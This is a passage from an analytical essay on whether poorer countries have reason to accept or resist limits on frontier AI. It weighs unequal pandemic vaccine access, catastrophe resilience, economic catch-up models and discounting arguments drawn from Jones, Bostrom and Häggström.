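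The first result is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that clinics in Uganda could have given injections as fast as clinics in Ohio and that people would have turned up for them. Besides purchases by rich countries, Watson and colleagues list other obstacles, including manufacturers breaking delivery contracts, doses arriving close to their expiry dates, and some people not wanting them. Still, the second result assumes no extra doses, and it shows that a wait of a few months can lead to a great many deaths.

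Governments have tried to fix this for the next pandemic. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to the WHO. Negotiators left the hardest part for later, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have finished the annex.

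Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 had produced no deal on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing by mid-November 2026, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), although Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefit sharing. More rounds will follow in January, February and March. The aim is to put the annex before the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If an AI-assisted pandemic began before then, poorer countries would have no more legal claim to vaccines under this agreement than they had in 2021.

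This suggests that a country's resilience depends partly on what other countries do. Ghana can train nurses, but it can't decide how many vaccine doses Germany buys. Incumbents could use other means, such as sharing vaccines, to reduce some of the severity that the shared-danger reply points to, so an official in Accra could fairly ask why they want to start with frontier limits.

### Farms and islands

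Poorer countries have more reason to expect to come through other catastrophes well. A farmer who doesn't buy fertilizer or keep money in a bank loses little when ports and payment systems fail. If AI agents took down the world's cloud services for a month, rural Malawi might fare better than most places.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents to assess which places would best survive several kinds of global catastrophe, including pandemics, large cyberattacks and long power grid failures. It found nowhere that was resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, but even it would need trade and foreign help. The qualities that came up most often were isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government, and decentralized systems without a single point of failure.

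Poorer countries can have some of these advantages. Isolation requires no money, and a village that grows its own food and draws its own water is about as decentralized as a place can be. Other advantages are much easier to get with money. The review describes how a country with a large industrial base could convert paper mills and breweries to food production, but Malawi has few of either. Some poor countries also depend on imported food. Egypt is one of the world's largest buyers of wheat, and a long interruption to shipping would be very dangerous for Cairo.

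The evidence here is thinner than for pandemics. Jehn and colleagues counted a trait as helpful if at least one document linked it to resilience, even if nobody had tested the link, and they say their country findings are illustrations, not a ranking. They also don't consider loss of control.

Islands are the most studied refuges. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two health researchers in New Zealand, compared 20 island states as places where people might survive an extreme pandemic and later rebuild. They scored each one on its location, population, resources and society. Three rich countries, Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, ranked first, second and third, well ahead of the rest. Poorer islands share their main advantage of being surrounded by water, but have less of what would help after they closed their borders.

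Even so, a closed border can matter more than wealth. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed, and about a fifth of the population died. The American governor of nearby American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of it. The two territories had similar populations and were similarly poor. During Covid-19, according to Jehn and colleagues, the more democratic islands ran more effective border controls and had fewer deaths.

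Malawi would struggle to quarantine itself because it has no coast and people cross its land borders every day to trade and visit relatives. Quarantine also requires warning, and if an attacker released a pathogen in several airports at once, it might be too late by the time anyone noticed. Being an island would not protect a country from an AI system that was altering the atmosphere or seizing computers everywhere.

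### Resilience in one country and release in another

A government might try to make AI safer to live with instead of limiting it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes this as a loop in which people identify and assess a risk from AI, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. The paper defines a resilient society as one that has the capacity to keep repeating this loop. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to be harder for AI than for, say, climate change, because the technology develops so fast and the path from a model to the harm can be indirect.

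If American hospitals patched their software within hours, laboratories spotted unusual infections early, and courts knew how to handle AI fraud, American officials might reasonably conclude that the country could tolerate the release of a riskier model. But the model would be on sale, or free to download, in Chad the following week, and Chad would not have America's hospitals and laboratories. A release that is safe enough for Americans could therefore be reckless for other people. An attack that blacks out a city for a day in a country with plenty of electrical engineers could black out a city for a month in a country with few.

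This argument has decent replies. Some defenses are easy to copy, as airports around the world copied new security checks after the September 2001 attacks, and software fixes can spread as fast as the models do. Poorer governments could also buy protection from companies in richer countries. The ugly side is that Chad would be paying American or Chinese companies to protect it from American or Chinese products, and the seller would have a good deal of power over it. The defenses that matter most in a pandemic, such as clean water, clinics and officials whom people trust, are also slow to build and can't be copied like software.

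*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that advanced AI could provide safeguards against the threats it contributes to, and cites a recommendation by Bernardi and colleagues that societies adopt AI-enhanced cyber defense. A country that needs such tools has some reason to want good AI soon.

The argument from fragility helps the shared-danger reply because it gives late-developing countries a reason to want stricter conditions on release than rich countries would choose for themselves. It can also backfire. If Chad is too fragile for a certain model, somebody in Washington may propose keeping the model out of Chad. That access control wouldn't protect people in Chad from a pathogen made in Europe or a cyberattack launched from Russia. Fragility is a reason for a condition on release that applies everywhere, or for helping Chad build its defenses.

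### India and the Democratic Republic of Congo

"Developing countries" are too varied a group for judging who would suffer in an AI catastrophe. In the sample of poorer countries that Gozzi and colleagues studied, Sri Lanka, El Salvador and Morocco had fully vaccinated more than half their people against COVID-19 by October 2021, while Ghana, Uganda and Zambia had vaccinated fewer than 3 percent.

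The gap between India and the Democratic Republic of Congo is wider still. India has several times Congo's income per person and makes more vaccines than almost any other country. In the spring of 2021, during a severe wave of infections at home, it stopped most vaccine exports, and countries that had been counting on Indian doses had to wait. By the end of that year, more than 40 percent of Indians were fully vaccinated, compared with fewer than 1 percent of people in Congo. Supply was only part of the reason. Congo had received 1.7 million doses that March and gave most of them to other African countries because it couldn't use them before they expired.

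India would still have a lot to fear. Its estimated death toll from Covid-19 was the highest in the world, despite its vaccine factories. Its shopkeepers take payments by phone and its cities depend on a huge electricity grid, so a serious cyberattack could do great damage. But it also has an enormous number of engineers to repair the damage, and a government that can negotiate with OpenAI or Anthropic.

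Most Congolese have no electricity, which makes them poor targets for a cyberattack. They are also very young, which helped against Covid-19 but might not help against the next virus. Congo's health workers have contained more Ebola outbreaks than those of any other country, often during war, and they know more about tracing contacts than most doctors in Europe. But Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with the sick and the dead. If a disease spread through the air as easily as influenza, Congo would need vaccines quickly and would again have to wait for others to send them.

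## What frontier limits would cost late-developing countries

To judge premise 3, we also need to know C, the cost of the limits themselves. Malawi would lose very little from a six-week pause in training, but it could lose a great deal if a treaty permanently banned models better than today's. C also depends on how much AI would otherwise have benefited Malawi, and economists' forecasts run from almost no benefit to the fastest growth in history.

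| Limit | What a late-developing country would lose | Do existing models stay available? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on training larger models | Better models, and whatever people would have invented with them, for as long as the pause lasts | Yes |
| Speed limit on using AI to build better AI | Nothing permanently, but the gains arrive more slowly | Yes |
| Permanent cap on capability | Everything that only a model above the cap could do | Yes |
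| Safety conditions on release | Time, while developers test a new model and fix its safeguards | Yes, unless the conditions also cover models already on sale |
| Ban on offering the strongest models for download | The chance to run and alter those models without relying on a foreign company | Yes, including copies that people already have |
| Cap on the computing power used to train any one model | The chance for a domestic company to build something above the cap | Yes |

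Almost all of the loss from frontier limits would be future improvements, because none of these limits has to take away anything that people in Nairobi use now. Companies retire old models, so a clinic that relies on one could still lose it, but nobody can recall a downloaded model.

### What existing models can already do

The best case that this loss would be small comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), although the Bank was not writing about frontier limits. The Bank argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building enormous all-purpose models. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that people can use through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, even where electricity and internet access are poor. Such tools already help health workers screen patients, farmers get better weather forecasts, and teachers plan lessons. The Bank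 thinks countries that import these tools must also adapt them to local languages, data and institutions.

IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. The Bank puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It thinks AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly improve power supplies, connectivity, skills and institutions.

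A pause in California wouldn't stop Zambia from doing any of that. If the main obstacles are power cuts and a shortage of trained people, Zambia could get more out of existing models for years without any advance at the frontier. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have reached similar conclusions. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, advise governments to build people's capacity to learn and adapt technology rather than focus only on access to AI. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used records of AI use up to February 2026 and found that a small group of professionals generates virtually all of the value from AI in developing economies, so most people there have barely begun to benefit from existing models.

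Mainstream forecasts of the gains are also modest. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD study, gives a central estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade. The estimate covers the OECD and G20 economies, which include India and Indonesia but not Malawi. In an IMF scenario with high adoption, AI adds about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over ten years. If the gain built up evenly and a limit delayed all of it by a year, the region would lose about 0.4 percent of its income each year. The true loss would be smaller, because a pause on larger models wouldn't delay the gains from existing ones.

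The United Nations Development Programme is more pessimistic than the World Bank and has warned that AI could begin a new era of rising inequality between countries, after about fifty years in which they grew more equal. Short-run evidence from the Bank for International Settlements points the same way. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* finds that advanced economies gain more from generative AI, partly because AI can help with more of their work and partly because they are better prepared. This isn't necessarily a reason for poorer countries to want limits. Slower AI might keep the gap from widening, but slower growth in Germany would not by itself make Malawi richer.

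### What might require better models

A weakness in the World Bank's case for small AI is that the most useful systems for a poor country may not exist yet. The economist Daniel Björkegren, who wrote *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026) with two colleagues, explains why in his essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*. Low- and middle-income countries employ fewer than 10 percent of their workers in skilled knowledge work, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. Today's AI needs a lot of guidance from such workers, so rich countries have many more people who can use it.

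A system that could do the whole job might reverse this. A shopkeeper with little schooling could ask it for a marketing strategy, and a patient could ask it for a diagnosis. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so a reliable AI doctor would be worth far more in Kenya. A frontier limit is also more likely to cover such a system than a tool that forecasts rain.

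Björkegren is cautious about how much this would help. Even highly automated systems would probably need expert supervision, and perhaps only the wealthier developing countries, such as Brazil and India, have enough experts. AI also struggles to understand clinics and markets that keep no digital records. More intelligence won't always help, either. Björkegren doubts that millions of data scientists would do much for small farms, because other things hold agriculture back.

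A country can also gain from AI it never uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, argues that most of the long-run benefit will come from things people invent with AI's help, such as cures, seeds and energy sources. Plant breeders now concentrate on American crops and conditions because research on poor countries' crops rarely pays. If AI made breeding much cheaper, a farmer in Niger could plant a better variety of millet without ever using AI. Such inventions could be the poorest countries' largest loss from a long pause. The loss would cover only inventions that need better models, since scientists could keep using existing ones.

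Frontier limits would also benefit some late-developing countries, so part of C is negative for them. Tadepalli expects heavy investment in AI to raise interest rates around the world, which could push indebted governments into default, and thinks that exporting services such as call-center work can no longer be a path to growth. Ghana, which defaulted in 2022, would benefit if slower spending on AI kept its borrowing costs down. Call-center workers in Manila would also keep their jobs for longer.

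### A world in which machines do almost everything

The cost looks very different if AI transforms the world economy. Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, modeled this scenario in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

The model treats an economy as a list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it for less than a worker. As AI makes machines cheaper and better, the automated share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve, reaching 100 percent in the leading economies after 15 years. As long as people have to do some of the tasks, a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can produce. Once all tasks are automated, machines can make more machines, and growth in the leading economies climbs from 2 percent a year to 18 percent.

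Poorer countries follow the same curve with an adoption lag, the years between productive use of a technology in leading economies and the same use in poorer ones. One reason for the lag is low wages. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer in Seattle who replaces a $65,000 worker with it saves $15,000, but an employer in Lilongwe who replaces a $2,000 worker loses $48,000. Poorer countries also pay more interest, have less reliable electricity, and do more physical work, which AI will probably automate later. In *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), a technical note to the model, Latham-Proença gives the lag as

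D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the number of years in which machine costs halve and R is how many times less favorable the ratio of machine costs to labor costs is in the poorer country. If R is 10 and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. History suggests a similar figure. Slow adopters got the internet, personal computers and cellphones about six to eight years after fast ones, and then used them less intensively.

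The lag matters so much because growth is fast. If B is the extra yearly growth from AI, then

income without the lag ÷ income with the lag = e^(B × D)

With 16 percentage points of extra growth, a ten-year lag would leave average incomes in poorer countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without it, since e^(0.16 × 10) is about 5. With 8 points, the factor would be about 2.2, leaving incomes at about 45% of that level. The formula is exact in the model from year 25, when both paths have finished the transition, but it greatly simplifies any real economy.

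The "fifth" is poorer countries' projected income with a delayed AI boost as a share of their income with an immediate one. It is not a loss from today's income or the cost of frontier limits. Latham-Proença starts these countries at $4,200 a person. With the model's central settings, they would reach roughly $7,800 after 25 years without any AI boost, $21,800 with a delayed boost, and $108,000 with an immediate one. Even with the delay, they would be almost three times as rich as they would have been without AI.

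Limits would put that gain at risk. Suppose they postponed the whole takeoff by a year. In the model, poorer countries would lose nothing for the first ten years, because their own boost wouldn't have started. By year 15 they would be about 2 percent poorer than otherwise, and by year 25 about 15 percent poorer. The eventual loss depends heavily on how fast growth becomes:

| Yearly growth in leading economies after the transition | Extra growth from AI | Effect of a ten-year lag on income | Eventual loss of income from a one-year delay |
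|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (machines do every task) | 16 points | 5.0 times lower | 15% |
| 12.1% (machines take over 75% of human tasks) | 10.1 points | 2.7 times lower | 10% |
| 7.7% (machines take over 50% of human tasks) | 5.7 points | 1.8 times lower | 5.5% |
| 2.5% (a small boost) | 0.5 points | 1.05 times lower | 0.5% |

Economists take both ends of this table seriously. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15 percent a year. The argument that a pause would cost little is therefore strongest if AI turns out to be disappointing. If AI is powerful, delay would cost much more, but the danger would probably be greater too, and poorer countries would have to weigh the two.

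A limit might stretch the takeoff out instead of postponing it. If the transition took 30 years instead of 15, the lag would make poorer countries about 2.7 times poorer after 25 years, rather than 5 times. Inequality between countries would be lower at that point, but the poorer countries' average income would be only about $10,400, less than half of what it would have been with the faster takeoff. The gap would also keep widening and reach the same fivefold size in year 40.

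Slower progress could even lengthen the lag, because the falling cost of machines drives adoption in rich and poor countries alike. If costs halved every six years instead of every three, a ten-year lag would become a twenty-year lag. A cap on capability needn't have this effect, though, because companies could keep making existing systems cheaper, and Malawi could go on adopting them while the leaders waited. So it matters a lot to Malawi whether a limit stops only the most dangerous new systems or also slows the fall in the price of ordinary ones.

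Latham-Proença doesn't present the model as a forecast. Its central scenario depends on robots doing most physical work, and the model leaves out trade, migration and international investment. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many poor countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions, and that AI could automate the low-wage work through which a few others caught up. If so, poorer countries would gain less from the takeoff and so lose less from delaying it. The model also isn't an argument against limits. Latham-Proença suggests that faster catch-up might be the second most important task for human welfare, after preventing catastrophe from AI.

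### Wages and the ownership of AI

Trade could change how frontier limits affect late-developing countries, and the Heckscher-Ohlin model is a standard way to think about how. In this model, countries export goods that make heavy use of the resources they have in abundance. Bangladesh has many workers without much formal education and exports T-shirts, while Taiwan has many engineers and exports microchips. In the model, trade also pushes the wages of similar workers together across countries, so rich countries are richer because more of their workers are skilled.

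Now suppose AI can do skilled work but not physical work. Skilled labor becomes abundant everywhere and its wage falls. The wage of less educated workers rises, because having more skilled work available makes them more productive. Skilled workers make up a larger share of the workforce in rich countries than in poor ones, so average wages in the two converge.

Incomes in rich and poor countries may still diverge, because money that used to go to skilled workers would go to the owners of AI models, chips and data centers. In one worked example of the model, rich countries own 80 percent of AI and the gap in total income widens. Poorer countries would have to own about two-thirds of AI to prevent this, and they currently own a few percent. They would probably still become richer in absolute terms, so a frontier limit would cost them income even if AI increased inequality.

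The model is very crude and leaves out growth and investment. Differences in skill explain only about half of the income gap between countries, and wages for the same work differ between Dhaka and Dallas. Wages could also diverge if AI made skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, or if robots replaced less educated workers first. Latham-Proença assumes that robots eventually do the physical work too, which is largely why the two models differ so much on what happens to workers in poor countries.

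The result about ownership also depends on AI companies being able to charge much more than their costs. With enough competition, the price of AI would fall toward the cost of running it, and most of the gain would go to users, including those in poor countries. Frontier limits could weaken that competition even if they didn't delay any models. If only two or three companies could afford to comply with the rules, those companies could keep their prices high, and customers in Lagos would pay more.

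### Cheap limits and costly ones

A pause of a few months looks cheap for nearly every late-developing country. Under the modest forecasts it costs a fraction of a percent of income, and in Latham-Proença's model the loss arrives only after a decade. A ten-year pause or a permanent cap could cause very large losses if AI would otherwise have brought rapid growth or cures for major diseases. Much would depend on whether the rules had an end date, or at least a test that developers could realistically pass.

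Conditions on release do little harm to poorer countries if everyone waits about equally long. They do more harm if incumbents can use a new model inside their own companies while everyone else waits for permission to buy it, because the leaders would keep advancing and the adoption lag would grow. A ban on downloading the strongest models would do little harm to small AI, which can run on weaker ones, but a country that needed the strongest models would depend on a foreign supplier. The World Bank warns against depending on any single supplier.

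Caps on computing power would take little away from most poor countries, although they sound the most like pulling up a ladder. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that heavily indebted governments have little money for expensive AI industries but can adopt the technology.

India might want to build its own frontier models, and how a cap would affect it depends on the cap's form. If every developer faced the same ceiling, American and Chinese companies would have to stop there while Indian ones kept advancing towards it, so the cap could make it easier for India to catch up. But if a treaty gave each country a quota based on the computing power it already had, India could never catch up under the rules, however rich it became, and would have good reason to say that the incumbents had pulled up the ladder.

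## Whether poorer countries have reason to accept more risk for growth

A dollar matters more to a family in Malawi than to one in California. So a government in a poor country could agree with every warning about frontier AI and still think its people have reason to accept more risk for growth than Californians do. Britain and the United States filled their cities with coal smoke while getting rich, and cleaned up the air later. If poorer countries can reasonably make a similar choice about AI, premise 3 of the shared-danger reply is doubtful, because safety that is worth the lost growth to Californians may not be worth it to Malawians.

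### Three kinds of discounting

Economists might call this choice discounting, which means giving a future or uncertain loss less weight than a present or certain one. But people use the word for several things that have very different implications for AI.

The simplest reason to give the future less weight is impatience. An impatient person would rather have a good meal today than an equally good one next year, just because today comes sooner. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who worked out the standard theory in 1928, thought it indefensible for a society to give later generations less weight just because they come later.

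People also discount future money because they expect to be richer. An extra $100 does less for someone with $4,000 a year than for someone with $2,000. The Ramsey rule combines this with impatience:

r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the yearly discount rate on money, ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of income, and η measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, a country growing at 2 percent should discount future money at 3 percent, and one growing at 7 percent should discount it at 8 percent. A fast-growing country like Vietnam would therefore have good reason to discount heavily, unlike Malawi, where income per person has barely grown in recent years.

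The Ramsey rule applies to small sums in a future that goes roughly as expected. A catastrophe could leave the survivors poorer than they are now. An extra dollar would then be worth more to them, so the growth term would change sign. The rule also makes little sense for deaths, because being richer in 2035 doesn't make anyone mind dying less.

The last kind of discounting concerns the money value of small risks. Suppose American workers will take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death if it pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand such workers would collect an extra $10 million in total, and about one would die, so economists would put the "value of a statistical life" at $10 million. Workers with a twentieth of the income might take the same risk for $50, which gives a value of $500,000.

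The poorer workers accept $50 because it buys a lot of things they badly need, not because their lives are worth a twentieth as much or because they care less about staying alive. The figure is useful when a government is spending its own people's money, since Malawi would be foolish to pay for American-style highway barriers if the same money could save more people in clinics. It is misleading for adding up losses across countries, because a million deaths in Malawi then count as a smaller loss than a hundred thousand in Ohio. Economists did something like this in the 1990s for a United Nations climate report, and several developing countries were understandably furious.

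A Malawian official can reasonably give up less growth for Malawians' safety than a richer country would for its own people, but an American official can't use that tradeoff to decide how much danger to impose on Malawians.

### How much danger a higher income is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much danger growth could justify. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes income grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the higher income.

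Suppose that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount, and count death as zero. Let v be the value of staying alive at current income. Jones sets v at about 6 for Americans, which means that a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in a year. After T years of AI, welfare is v + 0.1T, and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−0.01T). Multiplying these gives expected welfare, which is highest when

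v + 0.1T = 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10

With v at 6, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise income 55-fold and carry about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

That alarming result depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. With the logarithm, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. If that dollar is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four or five years, with income up by 57 percent and an accumulated risk of about 4 percent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for incomes far above any that people have had.

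Now suppose society starts with a twentieth of American income. Its v is 6 − ln(20), or about 3, and in the logarithmic version it should run the AI for 70 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. It would stop at the same income as the Americans, but it needs more years to get there and has to take the 1 percent risk in each extra year.

This supports the idea that poorer people should accept more danger, but only because Jones's model gives everyone the same growth. To see what happens when they don't get the same growth, consider a single gamble. With probability p a person dies, and otherwise their income is multiplied by G. Let D be the natural logarithm of G. The gamble is worth taking if

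(1 − p) × (v + D) > v

so the break-even risk, the highest chance of catastrophe at which the gain is still worth taking, is

D ÷ (v + D)

| Person | v | Income multiplied by | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| A twentieth of that income | 3 | 3 | 27% |
| A twentieth of that income | 3 | 1.5 | 12% |

If a richer person's and a poorer person's incomes both triple, the poorer person can accept almost twice as much risk as the richer one. But if the richer person's income triples while the poorer person's grows only 1.5-fold, the poorer person should be more cautious. The two can accept equal risk when the poorer person's income grows about 1.7-fold. So the poor may have reason to accept more risk than the rich if both gain by the same proportion, but less risk for the gains the poor are likely to get.

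The adoption lag makes unequal gains quite plausible. In Latham-Proença's central projection, the lag cuts poorer countries' gain after 25 years from about 14-fold to 2.8-fold. A person with a v of 3 who gets the smaller gain has a break-even risk of about 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for a rich person who gets the larger gain.

These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally. By the same formula, v reaches zero at about a four-hundredth of American income, which would mean that people that poor had nothing to live for. That's absurd, and suggests that v falls more slowly than the logarithm implies. If v were closer to 6 for everyone, poorer people would have less reason to take extra risks, even for equal gains.

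The formula also treats a catastrophe as certain death. If a pandemic would kill 2 percent of a country's people, even a 100 percent chance of the pandemic gives each person only a 2 percent chance of dying from it, which is well below all the figures in the table. By this calculation, a very large rise in income could be worth a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19, at least if the pandemic did no lasting damage to the economy. The shared-danger reply therefore holds against very large gains only if the catastrophe would kill a substantial part of the population.

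Frontier limits delay some of the gains from AI but don't require a country to give it up. The reply therefore only has to show that they reduce risk by a much smaller amount than would justify giving up AI. A limit that permanently lowers income by a small fraction is worth having if it cuts the chance of death by more than roughly that fraction divided by v. For a person with a v of 3, a 0.4 percent loss of income is worth accepting for a cut of about 0.13 percentage points. A 15 percent loss, the eventual cost of a one-year delay in Latham-Proença's fastest scenario, would require a cut of about 5 points, without adjusting for how late the loss arrives.

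A rich person with a v of 6 would accept either loss for half as much safety. This is a problem for anyone who thinks poorer countries should want exactly the same limits as rich ones. A limit could cost both the same percentage of income and make both equally safe, yet be worthwhile only for the rich.

### The argument that the worse off should hurry

AI might save lives as well as raise incomes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the tolerable risk in Jones's model becomes much greater if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. His argument centers on these medical gains. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

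Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

The choice is different if people can wait while researchers make the system safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months if the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens the delay to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is again the best choice.

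Bostrom then argues that the poor, the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy. The worse off have "less to lose and more to gain", and some of them will die if they wait. A society that gives extra weight to helping its worst-off members should move faster still. Bostrom also considers that poor countries have younger populations, who might be able to wait longer, but people in rich countries live so much longer that they still have more years left on average.

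This is the best argument I know of that poor countries should resist frontier AI limits, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it.

 

The argument depends on an assumption about who gets the treatments. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but his paper leaves out that question, which is the most important one for Malawi. If superintelligence gave Americans 1,400 years and Malawians, after a long wait for the treatments, only another 20, the 97 percent limit would apply to Americans and the 33 percent limit to Malawians. Malawians, who have the most to gain in principle, would then have reason to be far more careful. Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries late enough to make this a serious worry.

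Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Around nine in ten babies are born in low- and middle-income countries, so most of the people he leaves out would be born there. Counting them would make extinction much worse, but it would not make a delay of a few years much worse. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and says other considerations matter too.

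The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this infuriating. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this calculation and postpone the one that includes future generations. He also thinks most people would refuse to trade a substantial chance of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom would presumably reply that people can misunderstand their own interests, as a footnote in his paper suggests. That may be true, but it is an uncomfortable reason for risking their lives.

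Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Most people live in low- and middle-income countries, so this rule would give them a great deal of power over the decision. It doesn't settle how they should vote, and a majority might choose to go ahead.

Even if Bostrom is right about all of this, poorer countries need not oppose every frontier limit. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system. Conditions on release would fit that plan well, whereas a slowdown in training would often conflict with it. Bostrom also warns that a clumsy pause could push work toward less careful developers or into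 secret military programs.

### Growth as protection

The economist Thomas Schelling made a different argument for putting growth first. In the 1990s, he suggested that poor countries' best defense against climate change was their own development. Farmers are much more exposed to the weather than office workers, and well-fed people with access to clinics are less likely to die of the diseases that a warmer climate might spread. A country that sacrificed growth to prevent warming could end up more vulnerable than if it had ignored warming and grown rich.

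This argument works fairly well for a pandemic. If income still protected people as much as it did in the 1918 influenza, a country that doubled its income could roughly halve its death rate, which is more than most frontier limits could reliably achieve.

But even at 5 percent growth a year, which would be excellent for most poor countries, income takes 14 years to double. After five years, income would be 28 percent higher and the death rate perhaps a fifth lower. Schelling was writing about a danger that would build up over a century, and a country can change far more in that time than it can before the next few generations of AI models come out.

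Growth also doesn't protect against the extreme form of loss of control, which would kill people in rich countries too. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a version of the argument that does cover extinction. As Bostrom summarizes it, humanity is in a dangerous period in which it can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth could shorten that period and so improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the danger for a while. But the wealth that matters here is mostly that of the countries and companies that could pay for safety work, so Malawi could double its income without making a model built in California any safer.

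Schelling's argument is also weaker against frontier limits than against cuts in fossil fuels. A poor country in the 1990s needed cheap energy to grow, and that meant burning coal or oil. A cap on new AI models would leave Malawi other ways to grow. The argument is just as strong, however, if the growth has to come from AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### A danger five years away

Officials dealing with hunger and unpaid teachers may regard an AI catastrophe as remote, meaning either that it is unlikely, which is a matter of p₀, or that it is far off in time. If they mean far off, discounting helps their case much less than it did in the climate debate.

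Development banks have often used discount rates of around 10 percent a year to judge projects in poor countries. That is very high for deaths, since much of it reflects the expectation of being richer later. Even so, a loss five years away keeps 62 percent of its weight:

| Years until the loss | Weight at 3% a year | Weight at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 62% |
| 10 | 74% | 39% |
| 20 | 55% | 15% |
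| 100 | 5% | 0.007% |

A government that discounts at 10 percent can practically ignore a disaster in the next century, but not one in 2031. Many people who work on AI think dangerous systems could arrive by then. Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a data center", which Haggstrom reports as possible from late 2026 or a few years after. In Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence becomes possible after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. Amodei has an interest in people believing the technology is close, and some forecasters still expect it to take decades. But at a 10 percent discount rate, even a disaster 20 years away keeps 15 percent of its weight, about two thousand times the weight of one a century away.

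A high discount rate also shrinks the benefits of moving fast. In Latham-Proença's model, a one-year delay costs poorer countries 15 percent of their income by year 25. At a 10 percent discount rate, that counts about as much as losing 1.4 percent today. If a catastrophe could happen in five years and most of the growth would take twenty, an impatient government has more reason to want limits than a patient one.

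Impatience alone doesn't give poorer countries a reason to reject limits on frontier AI, because its effect depends on whether the benefits or the danger come first. If AI brought Malawi cheap medicines next year and the serious danger came in 2045, impatience would favor going ahead. But if poorer countries adopt AI so slowly that the danger comes before the benefits, impatience is a reason to accept limits.

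### Public opinion and the BRICS declaration

People in poorer countries seem keener on AI than people in rich ones. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries the same year found a less consistent pattern. About half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea, which is also rich.

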